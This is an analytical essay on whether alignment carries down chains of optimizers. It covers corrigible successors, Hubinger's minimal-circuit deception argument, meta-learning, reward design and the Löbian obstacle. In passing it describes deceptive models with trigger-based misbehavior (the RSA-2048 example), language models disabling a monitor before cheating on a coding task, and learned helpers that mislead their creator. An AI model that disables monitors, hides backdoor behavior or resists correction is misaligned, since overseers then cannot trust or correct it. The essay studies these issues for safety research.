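Another approach is to write inheritance into the design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes corrigible descendants a separate clause in its definition of corrigibility. The accompanying theorem assumes that every agent the parent creates explicitly inherits the parent's values. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. A system can defer to its overseer and still do harm if the overseer approves a bad action, while a beneficial system may ignore its off switch. Passing corrigibility down a chain therefore does not make the last system aligned with anyone's wishes.

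Hudson tries to give the agent a reason to pass on corrigibility. The basic method lets an agent refuse corrections without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking them. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it chooses the same actions as before but accepts corrections.

To extend the method to a chain, Hudson lets the agent refuse corrections to every agent it creates as well, so that creating a correctable agent costs it nothing. The goal that goes into the transformation also includes a penalty:

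$$R_P(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \delta_P \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_{\text{NRC}}], \qquad \delta_P > \max Q - \min Q$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s* under the original goal, and *A*<sub>NRC</sub> is the set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals, so the definition covers every later generation. Since the penalty δ exceeds the gap in value between the best and worst actions, creating an agent without such a goal is never worthwhile.

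Ten years earlier, Soares and colleagues had warned against such penalties, including penalties for building agents without shutdown buttons, because an agent that still has a reason to avoid correction will look for a way around the penalty's wording. They compared adding such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Hudson's design partly answers the objection, because free refusal has already removed the reason to avoid building correctable agents by the time the penalty applies.

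The extension has only theoretical support so far. Hudson tested the basic method on three language models that could disable a monitor before cheating on a coding task. Telling them to pursue the transformed goal cut the rate of disabling the monitor from 73 percent to 1 percent, but none of the models had to build another agent. The proof for chains also assumes that we know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would cover a model that deliberately trains a route-finder, but it could miss an inner learner that forms within the model's own computation, because the model takes no separate action to create it.

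## Whether an aligned optimizer produces an aligned inner learner

Even if alignment composes perfectly across two links, that helps only when O1 is aligned with O0 and O2 is aligned with O1. A separate question is therefore whether aligning O1 with O0 makes O2 more likely to be aligned with O1.

Suppose the first link holds with probability 0.9, and the second holds with probability 0.5 when the first does. Then both hold with probability 0.45. If the second link also holds with probability 0.5 when the first fails, aligning the model does not make its learner any more likely to be aligned.

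### Forwarding a guarantee

Hubinger described this difficulty in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a proposal for preventing rare but serious misbehavior. The aim is a model that always behaves acceptably, where honest mistakes and achieving nothing both count as acceptable. Ordinary training rewards good behavior only on average, so the proposal adds an adversary, a second system that looks for situations in which the model would misbehave.

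Some of these situations are impossible to construct in advance. For example, a deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. The adversary's task is "relaxed" because it only has to describe an input, such as one that contains these factors, and an overseer can then estimate what the model would do.

Even if developers had a strong guarantee that the model is not deceiving them, they would still have to forward that guarantee, or carry it over from the training process to the learning process inside the model. Hubinger warns that "even if a model's objective is aligned, its search process might not be".

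His example is a model that runs its own risk minimization. In the standard version of this procedure, the model considers many policies and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the examples it has:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\pi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is a situation, *y* is the right response to it, and ℓ measures the error. Even if ℓ is exactly what the designers want, several policies may fit the *n* examples equally well but differ in other situations. Which of them the model learns depends on the inductive biases of its search process (which policies the search tries, and in what order), not on its objective.

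For instance, suppose the robot's model actually has the objective of reaching doors. It trains a route-finder in a building where every door has a green exit sign above it, and the route-finder learns to head for green signs. In the next building, green signs also hang at the corners of corridors, so the route-finder goes to the wrong place. This happens even though the model is aligned with the base optimizer and isn't deceptive.

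Hubinger also mentions that a deceptive model could deliberately run its search to favor policies aligned with itself over policies aligned with the loss. Those policies might then be well aligned with the model even though the model is misaligned with the loss.

Good behavior in training does provide some evidence about later behavior. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably for *m* steps, and we began with no idea of how often it would. If we start from a uniform prior over that rate, as Hubinger does, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in the next *n* is

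$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million good steps, the risk of a bad one in the next thousand is about 0.1 percent, but only if the later steps come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That assumption is doubtful for inner learners, because learning is most useful to a model in situations that its training did not cover.

### The minimal-circuits argument

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a theoretical example of a guarantee that does not carry through from one level to the next. Christiano had asked whether the fastest way to solve a task could ever involve deception. If it couldn't, developers could get rid of deceptive models by selecting strongly for speed. There was some reason to hope for this, since a deceptive model has to spend time working out whether it is still in training, and an aligned model doesn't.

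Hubinger represents the fastest program by a minimal circuit, the smallest circuit of logic gates that performs well enough. He calls a policy deceptive if there is at least one situation in which it generalizes badly enough to cause a malign failure. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least *B* works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The tasks might include "classify this image according to this training data".
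2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. Each episode begins with a random draw of one of the original tasks, all equally likely, and then follows the rules and rewards of that task to the end.
4. A policy's score on the large task is its average score on the original ones. With *N* tasks, and *V* for the expected score of policy π,

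$$V_{\text{large}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(\pi)$$

5. A circuit therefore scores at least *B* on the large task exactly when it averages at least *B* on the original tasks. The smallest circuit that meets one condition is also the smallest that meets the other.
6. This circuit runs a deceptive policy on one of the original tasks, which is now part of the large task. So there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

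The pressure for speed doesn't reach the inner policy because it applies to the circuit as a whole. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a separate hard-wired solution to each takes 50 gates, or 50,000 in total, while a learner that can handle all of them takes 10,000. The learner is selected because it is smaller. But it works out its policy while running, so a policy that wastes steps checking whether it is being observed may add no gates.

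In this example, O0 is the score on the large task, and the circuit looks for a policy that scores well on whichever task it faces. Hubinger says that in a meaningful sense the circuit is trying to do the right thing. The first link holds, at least roughly, and the failure is in the policy the search finds. In a footnote, he distinguishes this danger from the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, since the problem may lie in the learned search process rather than the learned objective.

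To prevent the failure, developers would need a criterion that selects only searches that use the same criterion themselves. Selecting for small circuits doesn't do this, because the smallest circuit that performs a search need not search for small circuits itself. One proposed fix allows each gate's output to feed only one other gate. Tasks then couldn't share intermediate results, so a circuit could be minimal only if the part that solves each task was minimal too. This restriction has a severe drawback, because the circuit would have to recompute an intermediate result every time it needed it.

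### Objections to the argument

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception or about the circuit performing search, so it would work equally well for any other property that a policy might have in some situation, such as turning left. The proof shows only that if a minimal circuit for many tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a minimal circuit with the property. The conclusion about deception therefore depends mostly on the two assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general, but replied that the story about search makes the assumptions plausible.

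Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that if selecting for speed removes wasted computation, it should also remove the search and leave only its answer. Engineers use machine learning for image recognition because they don't know how to write the direct program, which might well be faster. The extreme case of a direct program is a lookup table that stores the right response to every input.

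Hubinger answered that a lookup table needs a very large circuit, and that finding an entry in a huge table could itself take a lot of computation. The table grows with every problem added to the set, while a learner stays the same size, so the learner is smaller once there are enough problems. The commenter accepted that a table would do worse on an infinite set of inputs but still expected a collection of good direct rules to do better than a learner.

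Abram Demski agrees about lookup tables in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a plan for formalizing inner alignment research. A full table for 30-bit inputs needs more than a billion entries, so a minimal circuit will use a cleverer algorithm if one exists. This is a good reason to expect sophisticated computation in minimal circuits, but a sophisticated algorithm need not learn. The commenter's doubt therefore still applies to any set of tasks where direct rules are compact.

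The second assumption is harder to assess, because Hubinger assumes that a task with a deceptive solution exists without constructing one. If no such task exists, the argument proves nothing about deception. The argument also doesn't apply directly to real machine learning, since gradient descent usually trains a network of fixed size rather than searching for the smallest circuit. The argument is good evidence against a general guarantee that fast programs are safe, but it doesn't estimate how often an aligned model would produce a misaligned learner.

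Tighter limits on computation may not help either. Demski considers a malign program that has to finish a long computation before it can turn against its operators. If the program is an AI traffic control system, it has to run for a long time anyway, so it could spread the computation over that period and stay within any limit on speed.

### Barnett's argument from competence

In *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, Barnett argues that the risk at the second link depends on how competent the model is. A model with low competence cannot create another optimizer, so there is no second link to fail. A highly competent model can create one, but it has a strong incentive not to create a powerful optimizer with goals different from its own, so it will align whatever it builds. The danger comes from models of intermediate competence, which may be able to build an optimizer but not to align it,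 or even to see that building it is a bad idea.

Competence probably grows during training, so a model could enter the middle range as it improves. Barnett compares this with humans, who can invent world-transforming technologies before learning to manage them safely.

Barnett's claim about weak models is true only of learners that the model itself creates. Gradient descent produced learners inside the small Transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied, and those networks did not need to be able to design anything. Barnett also notes that a "dumb" base optimizer might create a mesa-optimizer by accident. Even deliberately creating a learner may not take much skill, since a weak model with access to a computer could copy a few lines of standard code and start a training run.

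The claim about highly competent models too quickly infers an ability to align learners from a motive to do so. A more competent model can align stronger learners, but it can also build stronger learners, which may be harder to align. Suppose a model of competence *c* can build learners up to strength *c* − 2 and align learners up to strength 2*c* − 10. When its competence is between 2 and 8, it can build learners that it cannot align, and from 8 upwards it can align everything it builds. If it can align learners only up to strength *c* − 5, then however competent it becomes, it can still build learners that it cannot align. The model could avoid the danger by building weaker learners or none, but its safety would then depend on restraint rather than skill at alignment.

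One of Barnett's own examples shows why alignment might stay difficult. A language model learns to summarize scientific papers and creates a helper that describes equations in words. It trains the helper by rating the descriptions. The helper may then learn to write descriptions that the model finds as believable as possible, whether or not they are true. It could also give accurate descriptions until the model depends on it, and only then pursue a goal of its own. To prevent this, the model would have to judge descriptions that it needed help to write.

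The claim about the middle range holds only if the ability to build learners arrives before the ability to align them. A commenter thought that the methods used to align a base model could also align a mesa-optimizer, which would shrink the gap between the two abilities. That would help only if the methods work for the base model and the model knows how to apply them. People have built capable AI systems without knowing how to align them reliably, which supports Barnett, but this is only one case.

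### What the first link contributes

Barnett's argument doesn't require O1 to be aligned with O0. A model that pursues red things benefits as much from a route-finder aligned with it as a model that pursues doors does. If the two models are equally competent, they should be about equally likely to get one. On this argument, O1's competence aligns the inner learner with O1, and whether O1 is aligned with O0 only affects which objective the learner inherits.

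The two links could even be negatively correlated. To deceive its trainers, a model has to understand something about how training changes goals, and that knowledge would also help it align a learner with itself. An honest model without that knowledge might be worse at aligning its learner. Comparing the two kinds of model could then show stronger second links in the deceptive models, whose first link failed, although the cause would be their knowledge of training rather than their deception.

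However, an aligned model has no reason to hide its learner from the designers, who may notice a mistake that the model missed. If O0 penalizes reckless behavior, a model that shares this objective may also decide not to build a learner it cannot check. In both cases, the first link helps because of what O0 specifically rewards or penalizes, or because of the model's relationship with its designers.

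Developers who cannot control a model's objective precisely might still try to shape its early objective coarsely, perhaps by giving it a strong preference for cooperation or a low tolerance for risk. Demski discusses a research proposal of this kind. He replied that no formal result connects the outer objective with the mesa-objective, so even coarse shaping comes with no guarantee. Such shaping might still work, but if developers cannot guarantee that a model is cautious, they cannot rely on its caution to keep the next level aligned.

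### Avoiding learned optimizers or making alignment hereditary

Barnett originally concluded that developers should avoid mesa-optimization altogether. They could instead align a mesa-optimizer and ensure that it creates no further optimizers, or allow any number of levels and require each to be robustly aligned with the one above. Both alternatives seemed very difficult to him because they depend on predicting and controlling a model of middling competence.

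Commenters on *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* replied that avoiding learned optimizers was not a real option. One argued that artificial general intelligence can't be built without them, because it will need both learning and planning. Another said that models that optimize will be much more powerful and useful than models that don't, so incentives will lead people to build them. Barnett answered that systems might outperform humans in many important domains without running any optimization. This is possible, but it answers the objection only if it is true of the systems that developers most want to build.

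In the same discussion, a commenter proposed making alignment hereditary. A model would create mesa-optimizers using a standard technique that aligns each one with the base objective and also gives it the technique to use on any optimizer it creates.

In this proposal, the first link matters because the technique aligns the learner with O0, and a model with a different goal has no reason to use it. The technique also has to be very reliable. If it works 95 percent of the time in each generation and one failure breaks the chain, the chain has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations.

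Barnett worried that a model with the right objective might still have a faulty optimization process and so accidentally create a misaligned optimizer, most likely partway through training. This is the forwarding problem again. The other commenter agreed that hereditary alignment is hard but did not think it was obviously harder than avoiding mesa-optimization.

One candidate for a hereditary technique is what Demski calls the consensus algorithm, in which a system trains several learners, acts only when they agree, and otherwise asks for feedback. If at least one learner is accurate and benign, a malign learner cannot control the output, because it can only agree with the benign one or block the decision.

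Suppose each learner has a 10 percent chance of being safe. Ten independent learners would include at least one safe one about 65 percent of the time, but if the ten are always either all safe or all unsafe, the chance stays at 10 percent. Demski thinks that repeated runs of one training method would be strongly correlated, and learners trained by the same model might be too, since they would share its blind spots. He considers the requests for feedback a more serious problem. A malign learner could force a request at the worst moment, such as when a self-driving car is swerving to avoid a crash.

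In the 2023 note withdrawing his advice, Barnett wrote that avoiding mesa-optimizers no longer seemed a coherent aim and "just sounds like never building powerful AI". He also wrote that the post came close to addressing important problems such as robust delegation, or handing a task to another agent, possibly a more capable one, without losing control of the goal. He did not specifically object in the note to the claim that moderately competent models are the most dangerous.

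### Objectives and imperfect searches

In a comment on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, John Wentworth proposed a narrower definition of inner alignment that bears on how alignment fails to carry through between levels. He thinks the term should cover only the manipulation of an imperfect internal search, as when a malign subagent exploits its flaws. He counts the training data as part of the specification of what the designers want, as in his account of outer failures, and he also includes the prior (the initial weights given to different hypotheses).

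Wentworth gives the example of Dr Nefarious, an agent who wants to manipulate a model through its predictions about him. An accurate prediction lets him influence the model's users, while an inaccurate one is useless. Wentworth calls this an outer alignment problem because nobody has said what the model should do in such a case, even though it looks as if a hostile agent has got inside the model.

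Demski wrote that he was "more or less not persuaded". He argued that a problem can be both inner and outer, and that training is often not a search for the highest score on a well-defined objective. Engineers sometimes stop training before the loss reaches its minimum because they care about performance on data they don't yet have. If the loss is only a stand-in for what they want, finding its exact minimum may make the result worse, so treating every failure as an imperfect search is misleading. In the same discussion, Adam Shimi objected that a specification good enough to remove all other inner alignment problems would be about as hard to write as an exact description of the desired result.

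Wentworth's view implies that forwarding would succeed if the model gave its inner learner the right objective, data and prior, and then searched perfectly. It would then find a learner that was good by the designers' standards. Aligning O1 with O0 supplies only the objective. In the building with the exit signs, the data were inadequate because heading for green signs worked as well as heading for doors in every example the model used. The model therefore produced a learner with the wrong objective, even though its own was right.

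### Measuring the effect

An experiment could test whether alignment between O0 and O1 helps align the inner learner with O1. Researchers might train two groups of equally competent models, one to seek doors and the other to seek red things, with doors as the base objective for both. Each model would then train a route-finder in buildings where the model's target always appears beside a decoy, such as a green sign. The researchers would then separate the target from the decoy and record which one the route-finder follows.

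If 60 out of 100 route-finders in each group followed the model's target, alignment at the first link would have made no difference. If the figures were 80 for the door-seekers and 60 for the others, it would seem to help. The groups would need equally difficult decoys, since a green sign might be easier to confuse with a door than with a red object.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that researchers can recover a learner's objective from inside a small Transformer, which is one part of testing whether an aligned optimizer produces an aligned inner learner. They did not compare aligned models with misaligned ones, and I have not checked whether any experiment from 2025 or 2026 has done so.

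## How the outermost objective can shape the innermost learner directly

So far, O0 has shaped O1, and O1 has shaped O2. But in training, O0 often shapes the innermost learner more directly. Suppose gradient descent trains the robot over whole visits to buildings, including the early attempts in which the model trains its route-finder, with a reward only if the robot finally reaches a door. A model whose route-finder leads the robot to the wrong place then receives less reward whatever O1 is, because O1 affects the reward only through the route-finder's results. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning train agents in roughly this way.

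O0 exerts this kind of pressure if the inner learner's result affects the outer score and the outer optimizer can change something that affects that result. The optimizer doesn't have to change the inner objective, because the learner's starting point, its data and how long it runs also help determine the result.

### Couplings between levels

Behrouz and colleagues sort levels by update frequency and list ways one level can affect another. Only some of these ways let O0 act on the inner learner.

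In direct conditioning, the output of a slow component depends on the state of a fast one, but there is no backpropagation between them. Backpropagation traces an error in the output backwards to find how each parameter contributed to it. Without it, each component's update treats the other's state as fixed. Behrouz and colleagues give linear attention as an example, since its output combines a fast memory with a query that the slow weights produce. On this description, O0 puts no optimization pressure on the memory, and the slow weights can only adapt to whatever the memory holds.

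Linear attention doesn't quite fit the description. Suppose the memory *M* holds a single key *k* and a single value, which the slow matrix *W*<sub>v</sub> made from the token *x*. The output for a query *q* is then

$$y = Mq = (k \cdot q)\, W_v x$$

*W*<sub>v</sub> affects the output only through what the memory stores. If training treated *M* as fixed, *W*<sub>v</sub> would never receive a gradient and would keep its random starting values. Ordinary training differentiates through the memory, so training on O0 shapes what the memory stores without adjusting the memory directly. This is how the models of Liu and colleagues could compensate for a reversed inner loss by learning values of the opposite sign.

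Backpropagation can also run explicitly across levels, so that a single loss, O0, supplies the gradients for both the fast and the slow component. The two then differ only in how often they update, and O0 applies full optimization pressure to the fast component. Neither component has a specified objective of its own that could differ from O0, although training might still produce a mesa-objective in either.

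With a learned initialization, the outer optimizer sets the inner learner's starting state. Behrouz and colleagues describe a Transformer variant in which a linear-attention memory replaces a block whose weights would otherwise stay the same in every context. Training on next-token prediction sets the memory's initial state, and the memory then updates itself on the dot-product objective as it processes the context. O0 always shapes the initial state, but it shapes the result of the inner learning only if training measures the loss after the inner updates.

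One level can also generate the weights or the data of another. A hypernetwork outputs the weights of a second network, and if the outer loss measures how well the second network performs, O0 shapes that network through the hypernetwork. Data can be a weaker connection. A network in training generates the gradients that momentum accumulates, so O0 affects what momentum stores, but training doesn't change the rule for accumulating them. If the robot's model chose the buildings in which its route-finder practiced, O0 would influence that choice only if the reward depended on how the route-finder performed afterwards.

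### Learning a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted networks that could learn a new task from a handful of examples. They kept ordinary gradient descent as the inner learner and trained the parameters from which it starts. Their method, known as MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, such as fitting several different curves.
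2. For each task, start from the shared parameters θ and take one or more gradient steps on a few examples, which gives adapted parameters θ′.
3. Measure the loss of θ′ on new examples from the same task.
4. Adjust θ to lower the total loss of all the adapted parameters.

With one inner step of size α, the outer objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

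The outer optimizer adjusts θ to lower the loss of θ′, so a starting point θ that performs badly is acceptable if one step from it produces a θ′ that performs well.

To follow this objective exactly, the outer optimizer has to differentiate through the inner gradient step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues tried leaving these out. In a test where a network had to tell five kinds of image apart after seeing one example of each, accuracy fell only from 48.70 to 48.07 percent. Finn and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from evaluating the gradient after the inner update. If that holds more widely, O0 can shape an inner learner's result without tracking in detail how the learner reached it, provided that the measurement comes late enough.

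### A perfect score with the wrong inner objective

In MAML the inner and outer losses concern the same task. To see what happens when they don't, take an inner learner that adjusts a single number *x*. Its own loss is lowest at 1, while the outer loss is lowest if *x* is 0 after one inner step:

$$\ell_{\text{in}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x')^2$$

With an inner step size of 0.5, the step is

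$$x' = x - 0.5\,(x-1) = 0.5x + 0.5$$

The outer optimizer controls only the starting point. The best start is −1, which offsets the pull of the inner loss so that one inner step lands exactly on the outer target, 0. If *x* started at 0, the inner step would carry it to 0.5.

The table shows what happens if the learner keeps going. Its last column gives half the square of the current *x*, which is the outer loss if measured at that moment.

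| Inner steps taken | *x* | Inner loss | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.281 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The inner learner improves at every step on its own objective, but on the outer objective it is perfect after one step and then gets worse until it is as bad as it was before learning. This is a form of pseudo-alignment in which the difference between the objectives appears in a longer run rather than in an unfamiliar maze.

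The example becomes a three-level case if the inner loss belongs to a trained model. Gradient descent selects the model for bringing *x* to 0 (O0), but the model aims to bring *x* to 1 (O1) and runs a learner with that same aim (O2). O2 matches O1 and neither matches O0, yet the outer score is still perfect after one step.

Training over more inner steps postpones the problem. If the outer optimizer measures *x* after *n* inner steps, the best starting value is 1 − 2ⁿ, which is −3 for two steps and −1,023 for ten. The learner then brings *x* to 0 at step *n* and to 0.5 at the next step. No starting value keeps *x* at 0, because the learner continues to move it toward 1.

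Suppose the outer optimizer also chooses the inner target, *c*. One step lands halfway between the start and *c*, so a start of −*c* always gives a perfect score. The outer optimizer might pick a start of −5 and a target of 5, which after one step scores the same as a start and target of 0, the pair that agrees with the outer objective. Measuring *x* after both the first and second steps would separate the two pairs, since only a target of 0 does well both times. Varying how long an inner learner runs during training can therefore expose a wrong inner objective, as a blue door would in the mazes. A real network has far more than two numbers to adjust, so a few different running times would rule out some wrong objectives and leave others.

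MAML itself did not show this failure. Finn and colleagues trained a network to fit sine waves of varying height and phase after a single gradient step on ten examples, and it kept improving with more steps. An agent trained to reach different points on a plane also improved beyond the one update it had trained for. They took the sine-wave result as a sign that MAML finds parameters that make learning easy, rather than parameters that are good only after exactly one step. That is a fair reading, but when inner and outer losses share a task, lowering one tends to lower the other. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about learners whose inner objective differs from the outer one.

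### Giving an agent a different objective on purpose

In the worked example, the mismatch is an obstacle that the outer optimizer works around. In other cases, a mismatch can help the outer optimizer.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function a learning agent should have if the aim is to maximize something else, which they called fitness. If *h* is the history of an agent that learns from the reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness, the optimal reward function is

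$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where the average is over the environments that the agent might face. An outer search compares reward functions by the fitness they lead to, and the agent's own learning is an inner search for behavior that earns reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, because that reward is among the candidates. Whether it does better is a question for experiment.

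In their first test, Singh and co-workers placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. They measured fitness only by how many times the agent ate. But the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

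The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, even though water does not directly increase fitness. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

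The difference was more striking in a second test, where food was available only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps, in boxes that the agent had to open. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for a closed one, so the agent practiced opening boxes while they were still empty and could eat as soon as the food arrived. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent could not learn the value of opening boxes until the food arrived.

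Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the benefit to the agent's limitations. They simulated a bird that looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten, and whenever the bird eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The candidate rewards had the form

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

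Here φ<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently.

In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. At a planning depth of 0, it acted at random, and the choice of reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the best internal reward sometimes helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. From depth 8 upwards, the bird could plan far enough ahead to reach a meal from anywhere in the grid, and no other reward improved on the designer's own.

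Other experiments limited what the bird could perceive or represent. In the first row of the table below, it could see the worm only when standing on it. In the second, it couldn't tell two squares in a dark room apart, and in the third, a fan blew it away from the worm in a way its model of the world couldn't represent. In the last two experiments, the candidate rewards could also penalize places where the bird's predictions were unreliable.

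| Worms eaten per step | Random actions | Designer's own reward | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference agent in the first row keeps track of the corridors it has checked. In the other two rows, it takes the long way around the difficult spot. The best internal rewards led the limited bird to take the same detour.

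With the designer's own reward, the bird that couldn't see the worm ate about once in 116,000 steps, far less often than a bird that moved at random. This was probably because it kept returning to where it had last found food, the one place where the next worm never appears. With the best internal reward, it ate a worm about every 13 steps. That reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147.

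A search over rewards might just fit the quirks of a single environment. To check this, Sorg and colleagues took the best reward for the dark room and the best reward for the fan and tested each in the other environment, where it worked almost as well. This is only modest evidence of robustness, because both environments had the same bird and the same kind of task, and Sorg and colleagues call it small and preliminary.

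### Why aligned links are not necessary

The result can therefore be good by O0's standard even if the links are not all aligned. An outer optimizer that measures the final result can compensate for a wrong inner objective by choosing a suitable starting point, as in the worked example. It can also give the learner a different objective to compensate for the learner's limitations, as with the bird.

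This conclusion is about results. O0 and O2 remain misaligned throughout the worked example. They are also misaligned under Hubinger's 2020 definition, because the best policy for the inner objective takes *x* to 1.

The bird's reward could be called aligned because it gets the designer more worms, but it has that effect only for a bird with these limitations. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists it as a known result that an agent without relevant limits does no better with an optimal reward than with the designer's own. Such an agent could even do worse if it kept a reward that suits a weaker agent. If the bird could see every worm, a reward that gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating might lead it to explore when it could be eating. Sorg and colleagues did not test this.

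The compensation is fitted to the inner learner as it was during training. In the worked example, it depends on the learner taking one step, and in the bird's case, it depends on what the bird can't see. Either learner could undo the compensation by getting better at pursuing its own objective. Objectives that matched would not have this weakness, so alignment between levels can be valuable even though a good result doesn't require it.

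Measuring the final result also means running the inner learner to the end, which takes a lot of time and computation. A single lifetime for each of the 3,240 reward functions in the food-and-water experiment comes to 243 million steps, and the researchers repeated this for different environments and learning settings. That is feasible in a grid of 36 squares. For an inner learner that will run for months in the real world, the outer optimizer would have to score a short trial instead, and the rest of the run might go differently.

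### When training stops

The most serious limit is that O0's pressure ends when training does, as Hubinger and colleagues noted for a single trained model. In a nested system, the inner learner may keep learning after deployment, when O0 no longer scores its changes. Behrouz and colleagues describe the standard Transformer as an extreme case, in which blocks never update after pre-training but attention adapts to every new context. In the worked example, deployment begins at the second step.

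Some designs keep the outer search running during the agent's lifetime. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that adjusts an agent's reward using the experience it gains. Bratman and colleagues split an agent into an actor, which pursues its current reward, and a critic, which keeps choosing that reward according to the designer's objective. One version of the critic holds each reward fixed for a while before judging it, because the actor needs time to adapt and its first results can mislead. Bratman and colleagues gave this agent and a conventional one the same computing time per decision. In small simulated environments and in the board game Othello, the agent that spent some of that time searching for rewards did better by the designer's objective than the one that spent all of it choosing actions.

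The outer search can continue only if something keeps measuring O0 after deployment. Counting worms is easy in a simulation, and a game of Othello has a score. The robot would need a signal in every new building showing whether it had reached a door. If the designers could supply that signal everywhere, they would have less need for a robot that learns its own way around.

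## AI systems that train other AI systems

Suppose that, some months after deployment, the robot's trained model writes a training program for a second robot. The second robot has its own network, and the model chooses the data and reward used to train it. Gradient descent has already finished training the model, so no reward for reaching doors depends on what the second robot does. O0 can influence the second robot only through the model's choices.

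A learner inside a model can use only part of that model's computation, and it stops when the model stops. A successor, meaning a separate system that the model trains, can outlast the model, run on more hardware, become more capable and train successors of its own. But a successor is easier for people to check, because the model has to store the reward and training data somewhere, so people can read both, and they can test the finished successor before using it.

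Developers could try to restore O0's influence by rewarding the model for how well its successors reached doors. As with inner learners, this pressure would end when the model's own training ended, and here each trial would require a whole training run.

Alignment along the chain therefore depends on whether each system is willing and able to give the next one the right aim. Research on agents that prove things about their successors suggests that trust can decrease from one system to the next until none is left. Christiano has argued that errors can instead shrink with each step.

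### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if agents that have it choose to preserve it when they modify themselves or build successors. The agents in the paper take an action only after proving that it is good enough.

Let *T* be the formal theory in which the agent writes its proofs, *G* the statement that the goal is met, and □φ the statement that *T* proves φ. The agent takes action *b* only if *T* proves *b* → *G*. It now considers building a successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule in the same theory. It knows that the successor will take *b* only if □(*b* → *G*). To approve the successor, it has to get from "*T* proves that *b* is good enough" to "*b* is good enough", so it needs

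$$T \vdash \Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

for every action the successor might take. This looks harmless, since the agent already acts on *T*'s proofs. But Löb's theorem shows that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ itself. The proof is short:

1. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Theories strong enough for arithmetic allow this kind of self-reference.
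3. Working inside *T*, suppose □ψ. Then *T* proves □ψ → φ, because that is what ψ amounts to. *T* also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proofs. So *T* proves φ, which is □φ.
4. By the assumption, φ follows. *T* has now proved □ψ → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
6. From □ψ and step 4, *T* proves φ.

The agent can therefore trust the successor's proofs only about actions that the agent could have proved good enough itself. If φ is a contradiction, trusting *T* amounts to *T* proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent theory of this kind can do.

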